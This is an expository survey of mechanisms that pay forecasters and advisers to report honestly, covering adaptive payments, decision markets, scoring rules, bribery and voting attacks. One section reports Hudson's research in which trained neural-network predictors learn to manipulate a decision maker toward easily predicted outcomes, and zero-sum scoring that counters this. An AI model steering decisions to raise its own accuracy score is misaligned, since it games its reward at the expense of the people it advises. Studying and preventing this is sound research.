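Randomising the decision with softmax does make the lies smaller. With the same k and a sharp threshold, a forecaster with a 20-dollar stake in the decision will lie by up to 0.063 and change the decision completely, but he reports his belief exactly if it is above 0.4 or below about 0.33. Under softmax he always lies a little, because the decision responds to the report at every belief. Like the lottery for the bridge, softmax also leads to some wrong decisions even when he is honest.

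### Paying most where a report matters most

A designer who knows nothing about the advisers' stakes has no estimate of them to deduct. But she knows her target decision function f, so she can work out where a lie would do the most damage. The *adaptive-payment mechanism* of Wüthrich and colleagues uses f as its decision rule and bases the payments on the slope of f.

Let sᵢ(x) be the steepest slope that f can have in adviser i's report when he reports x, whatever the others say. Let Sᵢ be the total of sᵢ(x) over all reports from 0 to 1. Each report gets the weight

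wᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) + Sᵢ.

If n advisers can influence the decision and the budget is β, adviser i receives

(β/3n) · ( ∫₀^r wᵢ(x)(o − x) dx / ∫₀¹ wᵢ(x) dx + 1 ).

The 1 keeps the payment from going below zero. If the weight is the same everywhere, the integral reduces to o·r − r²/2, the quadratic rule. Otherwise, the curve of expected pay bends more sharply where the weight is higher. Half of the bending is spread evenly over all reports, so the truth is still the unique best report even where the report does not affect the decision. The other half varies with the slope of the decision. Advisers with no influence get a small quadratic fee.

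The payment rule follows the slope of the decision so that the limit on exaggeration is the same whether the decision is steep or flat at the adviser's report. Suppose that he has stake c and overstates his belief by x. Exaggerating slightly further gains him at most c·sᵢ per unit, where sᵢ is the slope at his report, and costs him at least (β/6nSᵢ)·sᵢ·x per unit in expected pay. Since sᵢ cancels, he stops exaggerating by the time x reaches 6ncSᵢ/β. With a plain quadratic rule, his lies would be largest where the decision is steepest, which is where they do the most harm.

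To get from lies to their effect on the decision, we multiply each adviser's largest lie by the steepest slope of f and add up the results. This gives Theorem 2 of Wüthrich and colleagues:

|F(R) − f(Q)| ≤ 6γ∇/β.

Here γ is again the limit on total stakes, and ∇ is the *differentiable sensitivity* of f, which equals n times the largest Sᵢ times the steepest slope that any adviser's report can have. The theorem requires a target with no jumps and a bounded slope. It holds whenever each adviser's report is a best response to some reasonable expectation about the others, even if the advisers are not in equilibrium. The designer can write the payment rule without knowing those expectations or γ.

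For small stakes, she could sometimes do better still. The error at a given belief is roughly the stake times the square of the decision's slope, divided by how sharply the curve bends there. If the bending is proportional to the slope, the errors are largest where the decision is steepest. Making it proportional to the square of the slope would even them out. The two choices give the same result when the target is always either flat or rising at a single fixed rate.

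Targets of that kind are also the ones for which Wüthrich and colleagues can show that their mechanism is close to the best possible. They call a target *bounded-linear* if it depends on the average report multiplied by a slope ℓ, possibly with two kinds of cap. One limits the final decision. The other limits each adviser's influence, by treating any report more than α away from some central value as if it were exactly α away. Under Theorem 3, the error for such a target is at most

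12γαℓ²/(βn),

and no mechanism can guarantee an error that is smaller by more than a constant times log(3n). The constant is large. In the general statement, the upper and lower limits differ by a factor of 7,680·log(3n) when stakes are small. The theorem therefore settles how the error varies with stakes, budget and slope, but says little about its size in dollars.

Some other targets are far outside this class. Suppose a city with 21 flood experts based its spending on the median report instead of the average. Any of the experts could give the median report, so ∇ counts each at the full slope of 100 million dollars. If the budget is 5 million and only one adviser has a stake, of a tenth of a cent per dollar, Theorem 2 bounds the error at 252 million, which is uninformative because spending can vary by only 100 million. A payment rule could in principle shift money towards whoever gives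 the median report, but in the adaptive-payment mechanism an adviser's pay doesn't depend on what the others report.

### What the flood city would get for its money

In the flood example, each adviser's report moves spending by 5 million dollars per unit at every belief, so the adaptive rule reduces to the quadratic rule described earlier, with k at about 83,300 dollars. Wüthrich and colleagues work out these payments but not how advisers with intrinsic stakes would respond to them.

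Suppose one adviser gains a tenth of a cent for each dollar the city spends. Exaggeration is worth 5,000 dollars per unit to him, so he exaggerates until x is 5,000/83,300, or 0.06, which raises city spending by 0.3 million dollars. If all 20 advisers have the same stake, and each can add 0.06 to his report without exceeding a probability of 1, the average report is 0.06 too high and the city spends 6 million dollars too much. Each adviser gains 300 dollars from the extra spending his own lie causes and loses 150 dollars in expected pay, so a net gain of 150 dollars each is enough to produce the 6 million in excess spending.

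For these stakes, Theorem 2 allows an error of up to 12 million dollars, while the lower bound for any mechanism is about 28,000 dollars. Part of the gap arises because the payment rule, which is designed to work for every smooth target, never pays out more than half of the budget in this example. If the city instead paid each adviser 250,000 dollars times 1 − (o − r)², the total would still be at most 5 million, but k would be 500,000. Each adviser would then overstate by 0.01, and the city would overspend by 1 million dollars instead of 6 million.

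### Budget, slope and caps

If all n advisers have the same stake C, the error under the adaptive-payment mechanism is

3Cℓ²/β

for a target that is linear in the average report. With C at 0.001, ℓ at 100 million and β at 5 million, this gives the 6 million above.

The error is inversely proportional to the budget, so a budget of 10 million dollars would halve it to 3 million. It is also proportional to the square of the slope, so a flatter decision rule would reduce it. Suppose the city flattened its rule from 100 to 90 million per unit, while still spending 80 million at an average belief of one half. The error from manipulation would fall from 6 million to 4.9 million, but when the experts were honest and sure of a flood, the city would spend 125 million instead of 130 million. That 5 million shortfall is larger than the 1.1 million reduction in manipulation. Flattening makes more sense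 when stakes are much larger or the budget is much smaller.

A cap on each adviser's influence narrows the range of reports that the payments have to cover. Suppose the city counts any report below 0.4 as 0.4 and any report above 0.6 as 0.6. The adaptive rule then triples the bending between those points, to 250,000 dollars. An adviser whose belief lies well inside the range overstates by 0.02 instead of 0.06, and if all 20 do so, the error falls to 2 million. The drawback is that spending now stays between 70 and 90 million, even if every adviser is certain that the flood will come. The cap therefore suits a city that already distrusts extreme forecasts, but not one that needs to respond to them.

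### More advisers

Wüthrich and colleagues suggest that a larger panel may appeal to practitioners, because their limit on the error falls as n rises with the budget and decision rule fixed. This is true if γ, the total of all stakes, is also fixed. But each new adviser may bring a stake of his own, and in that case the formula 3Cℓ²/β shows no benefit, because it doesn't contain n. Doubling the panel halves each adviser's influence, and so his motive to lie, but it also halves the money available to pay him, and so the penalty for lying. Each adviser therefore misreports by as much as he would on the smaller panel.

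When some advisers want more spending and others want less, the average stake is what matters for a linear target, with the stakes of those who want less counted as negative. The table applies the payment rule to several panels, each with a budget of 5 million dollars.

| Panel | Lie by each interested adviser | Error in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 20 advisers, each with a stake of 0.1% | 0.06 | $6 million |
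| 100 advisers, each with a stake of 0.1% | 0.06 | $6 million |
| 100 advisers, of whom 20 have a stake of 0.1% and 80 have none | 0.06 | $1.2 million |
| 100 advisers, each with a stake of 0.02% | 0.012 | $1.2 million |
| 20 advisers, half with +0.1% and half with −0.1% | 0.06 up or down | none |

A larger panel therefore helps if the added advisers have no stake or want different outcomes from one another. If each adviser's stake were equally likely to be plus or minus 0.1%, the error would typically be about 1.3 million dollars with 20 advisers and 0.6 million with 100. A larger panel also helps if the advisers' stakes add up to a fixed total, as they do when a briber will not offer more in total than he stands to gain. It does not help if the whole profession wants the barrier.

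In that last case, the city would do better to estimate the stake and deduct it, as Boutilier proposes. If the target is linear, the city needs to estimate only the average stake. Suppose it deducts a tenth of a cent per dollar of spending from every adviser's fee. Advisers with larger stakes will still exaggerate and those with smaller ones will understate, but the errors cancel if a tenth of a cent is the right average. If the estimate is off by a fifth, the error is 1.2 million dollars, compared with 6 million with no deduction.

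If the city uses the answer only to set fees, it can't get the estimate just by asking, as with Cowgill's manager. Boutilier mentions early results, obtained with Sandholm, that a decision maker who always takes the action that is best for her cannot in general get honest reports of both the forecast and the stake. The city would have to rely on property records, consulting contracts and similar evidence.

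A larger panel also weakens each adviser's incentive to study the question. Wüthrich and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, though their model leaves it out. Suppose an adviser's first guess is 0.2 too high and weeks of study would correct it. On a panel of 20, the correction raises his expected pay by about 1,670 dollars. On a panel of 100 with the same budget, the increase is only about 330 dollars, which may not cover his time.

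## How payment for accuracy can itself distort advice

A decision maker who asks what each of her possible actions would lead to sees only the result of the one she takes. A carmaker that cancels a new model, for example, never learns whether it would have sold. An adviser paid for the accuracy of his forecast therefore has a reason to care which action she takes, even if he has no outside stake, because some results are easier to predict than others.

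### Paying for predictable results

Oesterheld and Conitzer give a simple example in *Decision Scoring Rules*. An adviser recommends an action and forecasts its outcome, and the decision maker follows the recommendation. The best action could lead to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. The decision maker pays the adviser by a version of Brier's score, which is twice the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities he gave. An honest forecaster expects to earn the sum of the squares of the true probabilities. This is 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad one, so the adviser expects to earn more by recommending the bad action.

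With ten possible outcomes and a payment of $1,000 per point, the adviser expects to earn $100 if he recommends the good action and $1,000 if he recommends the bad one. He therefore recommends the bad action and forecasts its result honestly. The decision maker can't catch him by checking his record, because his forecasts always come true.

The problem disappears if the decision maker can see how the rejected option would have turned out. A fund that asks which of two shares to buy, for example, can look up both prices a year later. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), a paper on paying for advice given in ordinary language, shows that in such cases she can pay the adviser according to how well his recommendation would have done, whether or not she followed it. When only the chosen option's result is visible, the paper still treats the limits that economists and computer scientists proved between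 2010 and 2014 as binding.

### Choosing the action with the best forecast

Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a decision maker who asks an adviser for a forecast for every action and takes the one with the best forecast, which they called the *max* rule. In their example, one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. Under the Brier score, an honest adviser expects 0.5 points if the decision maker takes the better action and 0.625 if she takes the worse one, because the worse action's outcome is easier to predict. The adviser can therefore gain by claiming that the better action has only a 0.2 chance of success. The decision maker then takes the worse action, and the false forecast is never tested because she doesn't try the better one.

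They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this under the max rule. With a single adviser, a rule that favours success can prevent it. One example is the quadratic payment k(o·r − r²/2), where o is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and r is his forecast for the action she takes. An honest adviser expects k·q²/2, which rises with the chance of success q. With k at 1,000 dollars, the better action is worth 125 dollars to him and the worse one about 31. He therefore wants her to take the better one, and he earns most by stating its chances correctly. Understating the other action's chances changes neither his payment nor her choice.

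That repair doesn't work when several advisers trade in a market. In Hanson's decision markets, traders forecast the result of each action in a separate market. The decision maker takes the action with the best final forecast and cancels the trades in the other markets. If she uses market scoring rules, she pays each trader for how much he improves on the previous forecast, but only in the market for the action she takes.

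*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that the chance for solar is only 1/3. He can earn something for correcting the solar forecast only if the company invests in solar. If he reports his beliefs truthfully, the company invests in wind and he earns zero. If he also falsely claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar and he expects to earn 2/9 of a point.

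Favouring success doesn't help here. Under the quadratic payment, a trader who moves a forecast from p to his own belief q expects to earn k(q − p)²/2, which is positive for good and bad news alike. He wants the company to take the action on which he can correct the market most. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule makes honesty each trader's best choice in a market that ends with the max rule, even if traders think only about the pay for their current forecast. (Traders who think further ahead may also mislead one another.)

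### Giving every action a chance

The decision maker can restore honesty by sometimes taking an action at random. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have her choose by a lottery that gives every action some chance, then divide each trader's score by the probability of the action she took. Forecasts about an unlikely action are rarely scored, but dividing by its small probability raises those scores in proportion. The two effects cancel, so a trader expects the same pay as if she had tried every action and scored every forecast, and he no longer gains by changing the lottery's odds.

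Suppose the energy company takes its preferred option with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and pays $1,000 per point. The trader's correction to the solar forecast is now worth an expected $222, whichever option the company prefers. If he claims that wind has no chance, he gains nothing on solar and loses an expected $320 on wind.

Chen and colleagues prove that traders can have a strict incentive to be honest about all actions only if the lottery gives every action a positive chance. Their argument compares two traders who agree about everything except the result of an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given forecast earns both traders the same expected pay, so the best forecast for one is also best for the other, and they can't both have a strict incentive to tell the truth.

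The smaller an action's chance of being drawn, the larger the payments if it is drawn. If the company draws solar after giving it a 5% chance and solar loses money, the company owes the honest trader about 13,300 dollars. If solar makes a profit, he owes the company the same amount. With a 1% chance, the sum is about 66,700 dollars, though his expected gain is still 222 dollars. As the chance approaches zero, the company's worst-case loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues assume that the trader is indifferent to risk, but one who dislikes it may not want to take part.

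The decision maker also has to go through with the lottery. Once she has the forecasts, she would rather take the best action, and if traders expect her to do so, their old incentives return. In the energy example, keeping her word does little harm, because a 5% chance of solar lowers the overall chance of a profit only from 0.400 to about 0.397. But a hospital could hardly promise to give one patient in twenty a treatment it believes is dangerous. The lottery also removes only the preference that the scoring creates. Chen and colleagues' model excludes outside payoffs, and a trader who owns land suitable for solar panels would still bias his forecast.

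Traders used to ordinary exchanges may find it awkward to state probabilities for every action. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents a version in which traders buy and sell securities instead, with the same expected payoffs.

### Giving the adviser a share in the result

If the decision maker can't accept a lottery, she gets less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer study *decision scoring rules*, which pay an adviser for recommending an action and forecasting its result, assuming she always follows the recommendation. They call a rule proper if the adviser can do no better than to recommend the best action and forecast honestly. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the only things a proper rule can give him a strict incentive to reveal are which action is best and how much she should expect to gain from it.

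Two projects can have the same average return even though one returns 1 million dollars for certain and the other returns nothing or 2 million with equal probability. If the adviser expected more pay for recommending one of them, he would still recommend it when it was slightly worse than the other. A proper rule must therefore pay an honest adviser the same expected amount for both, and for any other project that returns 1 million on average.

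Suppose he forecasts that all three returns are equally likely. This forecast is a mixture of the two projects, one third safe and two thirds risky. If it is correct, he expects the standard amount. If the project is actually the safe one or the risky one, he can expect at most the standard amount from this forecast, since otherwise he would gain by lying. The standard amount is the weighted average of his expected payments in those two cases, so he must expect exactly that amount in each. An adviser who knows that the project is safe therefore loses nothing by calling it a gamble, provided he gets the average return right.

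Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision maker's project. Owning shares gives him a reason to recommend the best action. If the decision maker sells the shares at rising prices, the adviser's purchases also reveal what he expects the project to earn, because he buys until the next share costs more than he thinks it is worth.

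Suppose a firm lets its adviser buy up to 1% of a project's profit, at a price that rises steadily with each additional share, from a project valuation of zero to one of 10 million dollars. If he expects the best action to earn 6 million, he buys 0.6%, paying 18,000 dollars for shares that he expects to yield 36,000. If he pretended to expect 8 million, he would have to pay 14,000 dollars for another 0.2% that he expects to yield only 12,000, leaving him 2,000 dollars worse off. The payment has the same form as the quadratic rule, with profit in place of the yes-or-no outcome.

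Shares suit a decision maker who wants the highest expected return, but some goals rule out this kind of payment. Chen and colleagues (2014) prove that she can get an honest recommendation from one adviser exactly when a convex function of the outcome probabilities can represent her preferences. A sports promoter who wants the closest possible match fails this test. An adviser's expected pay is a convex function of the chance that the home side wins, so he expects to earn at least as much when one of the sides is certain to win as when the match is even.

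### A share against an outside benefit

Shares also limit the harm from an outside stake, though Oesterheld and Conitzer don't model one. Suppose the adviser holds a fraction s of the project's profit and would gain b if the firm took a particular action that is worth L less than the best one. Recommending it costs him sL through his shares, so he gives honest advice only if

sL > b.

An adviser with a 1% share of the profit and an outside benefit of 20,000 dollars from the worse action recommends that action whenever it costs the firm less than 2 million. A 10% share lowers that limit to 200,000 dollars. But he receives a share of the whole profit, including the part that doesn't depend on his advice. If the project earns 10 million, a 10% share costs the firm a million dollars unless he accepts a lower salary in return. No share prevents every bad recommendation, because even a full owner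 would gain from recommending the worse action when it costs the firm less than 20,000 dollars.

Selling the adviser shares costs the firm less than giving them to him, but it also protects the firm less. Under the rising prices above, he expects to gain 18,000 dollars from the best action, which is worth 6 million. If he has an outside benefit of 10,000 dollars from another action, he recommends it as long as it is worth more than 4 million. If the outside benefit is 20,000 dollars, he recommends it even if it is worth nothing. A gift of 0.6% would have cost the firm an expected 36,000 dollars instead of 18,000, but even with the 20,000-dollar benefit, he would not have recommended an action worth over about 3.3 million less than the best one. Whether he buys the shares or is given them, his outside benefit gives him no reason to misstate what the recommended action will earn, so the firm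 may get an accurate forecast for an action worth 4 million without learning that another is worth 6 million.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find that when several experts advise the firm, none of them may profit from the project's failure if their private information could point in any direction. The firm must therefore ban short-selling (betting that the shares will fall). It also cannot pay experts by how much they change its mind, as a prediction market does. Two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected return must earn the same expected pay, even if one overturns the firm's plan and the other confirms it. The firm can pay some experts more than others only if, before hearing from them, it expected their information to be more useful.

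### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

A decision maker may be able to score forecasts against evidence she already has instead of the result of her action. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, consider a company that must choose between two product lines and has private evidence, perhaps from a small trial. The company asks its experts to forecast what this evidence shows, scores them on that, and then launches the product that looks best. The evidence is the same whichever product it launches, so the experts' pay doesn't depend on the decision.

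In their simulations, each party's signal about a product is favourable with probability 2/3 if the product will succeed and 1/3 if it will fail. Suppose success and failure are equally likely beforehand. An expert with a favourable signal puts the chance of success at 2/3 and the chance that the company's signal is also favourable at 5/9. An expert with an unfavourable signal reports 4/9 for the company's signal. The company can infer the expert's signal from either report. But both reports are so close to one half that, under the Brier score, the expert earns only a ninth as much from his information as he would if the company could score him on success itself. The company would have to scale up its payments ninefold to give him the same reward for honesty.

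A company without evidence of its own can give one adviser a share of the profit in return for his signal, and score everyone else's forecasts against it. It can also obtain a signal from two further experts through peer prediction, which compares their answers. Both versions, like the one in which the company has its own evidence, rely on signals that are independent given the true quality of the product. They also require that the expert who supplies the signal not collude with those who forecast it. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version with company evidence on simulated agents that learned by trial and error, and the agents performed almost as well as a calculation that used everybody's information. None of the agents had an outside stake. An expert who wanted one product to win would still gain by exaggerating his forecast of the company's signal, because the company acts on that forecast.

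### Setting forecasters against each other

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) removes the preference for predictable actions by scoring advisers against one another. Each adviser receives their own score minus the others' average score, so the payments always sum to zero. An easily predicted action raises everyone's score equally and leaves these differences unchanged. Hudson has in mind AI models trained to make accurate predictions, but the theorem applies to any advisers who seek a higher score.

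In one of Hudson's examples, an intensive care patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The outcome is easier to predict without the care, so a single forecaster expects 0.82 Brier points if the hospital withholds it and 0.68 if the hospital provides it. He gains by claiming that care would raise the risk of death to, say, 95%, so that the hospital withholds it. Now suppose there are two forecasters, each scored relative to the other, and the hospital uses the lower forecast of the risk of death for each option. If one says the risk with care is 20% and the other says 95%, the hospital provides care, and the liar expects to lose 1.125 points to his rival. If both say 95%, the hospital withholds care and both score zero, but either could gain 1.125 points by switching to the truth. A forecaster could instead get the hospital to withhold care by understating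 the risk of doing so, but he would then lose points when the hospital scored that forecast.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes her best action and every adviser forecasts its result honestly. This holds however she ranks forecasts, as long as her ranking is complete and consistent, so even the sports promoter could use the scheme. Hudson also proves that any scoring rule that gives this guarantee and treats outcomes and advisers symmetrically must have the same zero-sum form, apart from an added amount that an adviser's own report cannot affect.

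A decision maker who doesn't want to discard every unfavourable forecast can use the average forecast if she has two advisers and maximises expected utility. With three or more, all of them may understate the best action by so much that no single adviser can correct the average, so the lie can persist. Hudson's 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules* solves this by having her occasionally leave a randomly chosen adviser out of the average. The basic scheme gives advisers no strict incentive to be honest about actions she doesn't take. She could create one by always choosing an action on which they disagree, but then even the slightest error in anyone's forecast could lead her to a terrible action.

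The theorem makes the strong assumption that all the advisers know the true probabilities. People usually consult several advisers because they know different things. In the energy example, suppose one adviser correctly puts solar's chance of a profit at 1/3, another mistakenly puts it at 2/3, and both put wind's at 2/5. The company believes the more favourable forecast and invests in solar. Averaging the forecasts would lead to the same mistake, since it would put solar at 1/2, still above wind. The better-informed adviser expects to win 2/9 of a point from his colleague if the company invests in solar and nothing if it invests in wind, so he has no reason to prevent the error.

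Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision maker chose actions at random but favoured those with better forecasts, and the training let the networks exploit their influence on the choice. Networks trained on accuracy alone became the most accurate about the actions taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept rising. A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same network against each other reduced the manipulation faster than training the network where it had no influence on the choice. Hudson produced the two forecasts by switching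 off random parts of the network, so the experiment covers small disagreements but not advisers with separate sources of information.

Two advisers also make a simpler scheme possible. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, one expert recommends an action and is paid in proportion to what it yields, while a second forecasts its result and receives a Brier score. The forecaster can't change the decision, so he has no reason to distort his forecast, and the two experts don't need to have the same information. The decision maker must be able to put a value on the result to pay the first expert. Hudson's scheme doesn't require this, but she has to rank whole forecasts, which may be harder when each covers hundreds of possible results. The two roles are no longer separate if the forecaster speaks first and his forecast influences the recommendation.

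### Forecasters who can change the outcome

A forecast can change the outcome without going through a decision maker. If a respected analyst publishes a 40% chance that a bank will fail, a few depositors may leave, and 40% may turn out to be right. If he publishes 95%, all the depositors may leave, and 95% may turn out to be right. Either forecast would then be honest, but he would expect a Brier score of 0.52 from the first and 0.905 from the second, where 1 is perfect. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) identifies the danger that an expert paid for accuracy may prefer whichever self-fulfilling forecast leaves the least uncertainty.

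Some forecasters can also affect the outcome they are forecasting. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, describe company prediction markets whose assets pay out if, for example, a new factory opens by the end of the quarter. An employee who works on the factory could bet against an on-time opening and then delay it. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, study how to pay forecasters without giving them a reason to do this. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if no forecaster can gain by making the outcome worse for the decision maker.

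For one forecaster, the quadratic payment meets this condition if the outcome o is 1 when the factory opens on time. Whatever he has forecast, he never earns more from a delay. A market brings the problem back, because it pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast. Suppose the current forecast is 0.9 and k is 1,000 dollars. If the next trader agrees with the forecast, he earns nothing by repeating it. But if he can stop the factory from opening on time, he can forecast zero, cause the delay and earn 405 dollars.

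The company can prevent this by paying each forecaster separately, so that all of them gain from an on-time opening. But a market with k at 1,000 costs at most 500 dollars however many people take part, while separate payments to 20 forecasters can cost 10,000. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one that ignores the danger. They find a similar cost when the mechanism designer is unsure what the decision maker wants or when forecasters can take only certain actions.

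Zero-sum scoring does not protect against sabotage, because a forecaster gains whenever his rivals' predictions turn out wrong. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, an online post about Hudson's scheme, a reader imagines that everyone expects Bob to win the presidency. One forecaster could bribe Bob to drop out and then predict that Alice will win. The person replying agrees, but relies on the fact that a purely predictive model can, by default, only make predictions.

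## Making bribes too expensive to offer

A company that wants a bigger flood barrier will bribe an adviser only if it expects to earn more from the extra spending than the bribe costs. The city can't stop advisers from responding to a small bribe, but it may be able to keep their lies too small for any bribe to be profitable.

### What a bribe costs the briber

Wüthrich and colleagues add a construction company to the flood example. The company gains v dollars for every dollar the city spends, and it can bribe some or all of the advisers. Before they report, it promises each chosen adviser a certain amount for every dollar the city spends. Each adviser sees only his own offer. Because the payments depend on the city's spending, the company doesn't need to see the reports. If its promises add up to c dollars per dollar spent, it keeps v − c.

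Let f be what the city would spend on honest reports, and let κ be the amount by which spending rises for each unit of c. The company then makes

(v − c)(f + κc).

Without a bribe, the company makes vf. Offering one changes its profit by c(vκ − f − κc). For each unit it promises, the company gains vκ from the extra spending but gives up f, because the adviser takes his cut of everything the city spends, including what it would have spent anyway. If vκ is below f, even the smallest promise leaves the company worse off than offering no bribe, and a larger promise increases the loss.

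In the flood city with 20 advisers and a budget of 5 million dollars, κ is 300 million, so an adviser who gains a tenth of a cent per dollar invested raises spending by 0.3 million. Suppose the company's profit is 5% of the investment and every adviser believes there will be no flood, so honest reports would lead the city to spend its minimum of 30 million. The company promises one adviser 1% of the investment. He reports 0.6 instead of zero, and spending rises to 33 million, which earns the company an extra 150,000 dollars. But it owes him 330,000, of which 300,000 is his 1% of the 30 million the city would have spent anyway. The bribe therefore loses the company 180,000 dollars.

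### How large the budget must be

Theorem 5 of Wüthrich, York and Parkes turns this calculation into a budget. If the city uses the adaptive-payment mechanism, no company offers a bribe as long as

β/v ≥ 6∇ / min f.

Here ∇ is the differentiable sensitivity of the target, min f is the least the city would ever spend, and v is the most the company could gain per dollar. All the advisers then report their true beliefs, and the city hits its target exactly, whatever those beliefs are. The proof substitutes the largest response that Theorem 2 allows, 6∇/β, into the company's profit formula and assumes the lowest possible spending. The city can write the payment rule without knowing v, but it needs an upper limit on v to know whether the budget is large enough.

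For a company with a 5% profit, the formula gives $100 million divided by the number of advisers. A city with one adviser would need $100 million, about as much as it might spend on the barrier. With 20 advisers it would need $5 million, and with 100 it would need $1 million. Half of each sum would be enough here, because the advisers respond half as much as the theorem allows for. A larger panel helps because each adviser has less influence on the decision, but the company must still offer each one a cut based on the whole decision.

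Theorem 4 gives a budget below which no mechanism works. If

β/v ≤ Δ / (16 · max f),

where Δ is the sensitivity from the impossibility theorem and max f is the most the city would spend, then for some beliefs the city misses its target in every equilibrium. (The equilibrium here is a *perfect Bayesian* one, in which each adviser must also respond sensibly to offers that the company doesn't end up making.) A mechanism that aims to be exact must use the target as its decision rule, because the company may be unable to reach anyone, and then every report is honest. But under that rule, as in the impossibility proof, there is always some adviser whom a small promise can move. With too small a budget he moves the decision so far that the company gains more from the extra spending than it gives away, even when spending is already at its maximum.

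For the flood city with 20 advisers, this lower limit is about 2,900 dollars, while the sufficient budget is 5 million. Wüthrich and colleagues describe the two conditions as matching for bounded-linear targets, up to a logarithm and the ratio of the highest to the lowest spending. The conditions do match in how the budget has to grow with the slope of the decision and the size of the panel, but this doesn't settle whether a better mechanism could protect this city for a few thousand dollars.

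The sufficient budget depends heavily on the city's minimum spending. If that minimum were 10 million instead of 30 million, with the same slope, the sufficient budget for 20 advisers would be 15 million. If the city might spend nothing, no budget would satisfy the formula, because a company facing a city with no plans to build loses nothing by promising a cut.

### A cheaper contract for the briber

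The company can reach that position with a different contract. Everyone knows that the city will spend at least 30 million, so the company can promise a share of whatever the city spends above that. Wüthrich and colleagues do not consider this contract, and the calculations that follow are not theirs.

With the same 20 advisers, the same budget of 5 million and the same beliefs of zero, the company now promises one adviser 1% of spending above 30 million. His incentive to exaggerate hasn't changed, so he again reports 0.6 and spending again rises by 3 million. The bribe now costs 30,000 dollars, and the company nets 120,000. The adviser also gains, because his lie costs him only 15,000 in expected fees. A small bribe of this kind is profitable whenever the average belief is below 0.15. At higher average beliefs, the company could raise the threshold to near what it expects the city to spend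 without the bribe.

The company does even better if it can pay for the reports themselves. An adviser who is sure there will be no flood loses about $41,700 in expected fees by reporting that one is certain, so he will do it for a bribe slightly larger than that.

| Bribe, when every adviser believes zero | Rise in spending | Cost of the bribe | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all spending, to one adviser | $3 million | $330,000 | −$180,000 |
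| 1% of spending above $30 million, to one adviser | $3 million | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.125% of spending above $30 million, to each of 20 | $7.5 million | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| About $41,700 to each of 20 for reporting certainty | $100 million | $833,000 | $4.2 million |

If the company can pay advisers for their reports, the impossibility theorem applies to the city again. The company only has to cover the fees an adviser loses by lying, so the two together act like one adviser with a 5% stake. Enlarging the panel doesn't help, because under the adaptive rule, bribing every adviser costs a sixth of the budget whether there are 20 or 100. The stronger quadratic rule, which pays each of the 20 advisers up to $250,000, would limit the lies to 0.5, but the company would still net $1.25 million.

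Theorem 5 therefore protects the city against one kind of bribe, which gives the adviser a cut of the whole decision. A gift of shares in the construction company comes close, since the shares pay out on all of its profits. Cash for a high forecast doesn't have this form, and neither does a bonus for every million above the minimum.

The city can make it harder for the company to pay for reports by keeping them secret. But an adviser's fee reveals what he reported. If the flood comes, he can show the company a bank statement with a payment of 124,600 dollars, which proves that he reported 0.9. The city could make the fee weaker evidence by adding a random amount to it, but this would expose advisers to more risk. Neither measure would stop the contract that pays on spending above 30 million, because it depends only on a public figure.

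### Bribes to voters that cost nothing

An outsider may be able to buy a group's vote for almost nothing by making each member's payment depend on how the others vote. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines three neighbours who own a green area together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and fill it with houses, which would harm each neighbour by an amount θ. The sale needs two votes. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus θ if his vote is decisive.

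Voting yes is now better for each neighbour whatever the others do. If his vote isn't decisive, he can't change the result and might as well earn the penny. If it is decisive, the developer will make up his loss. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the land for three pennies. The same contract works on a committee of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. It fails against a single owner, whose choice is always decisive. According to the published version of the article, Dal Bó (2007), a key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others.

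An attack on blockchain votes follows a similar plan. Some blockchain systems need to establish facts about the outside world and have no trusted party to ask. In a *Schelling* vote, participants state what they think is true, and everyone who agrees with the majority receives a reward, say 10 dollars. If each expects the others to be truthful, each does best by being truthful. In *The P + epsilon Attack*, Buterin (2015) describes an attack that he credits to Andrew Miller. The attacker promises 11 dollars to anyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if that answer loses. Lying then earns more whichever answer a voter expects to win. It earns 11 dollars instead of 10 if the truth wins, and 10 instead of nothing if the false answer wins. So everyone lies, the false answer wins, and the attacker owes nothing.

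One remedy Buterin considers is that voters could put down large deposits, with the losing side forfeiting more the closer the vote. The attacker must then credibly promise more than the deposit, although he still pays nothing if he succeeds. Another is that voters could agree that 51% of them will tell the truth and 49% will lie, so that the honest answer wins and the attacker has to pay the liars. But each of the 51% would rather be among the 49%, so the agreement collapses. The UMA protocol, a blockchain system that runs such votes, pays voters in a token that should lose value if people discover that the vote was corrupt.

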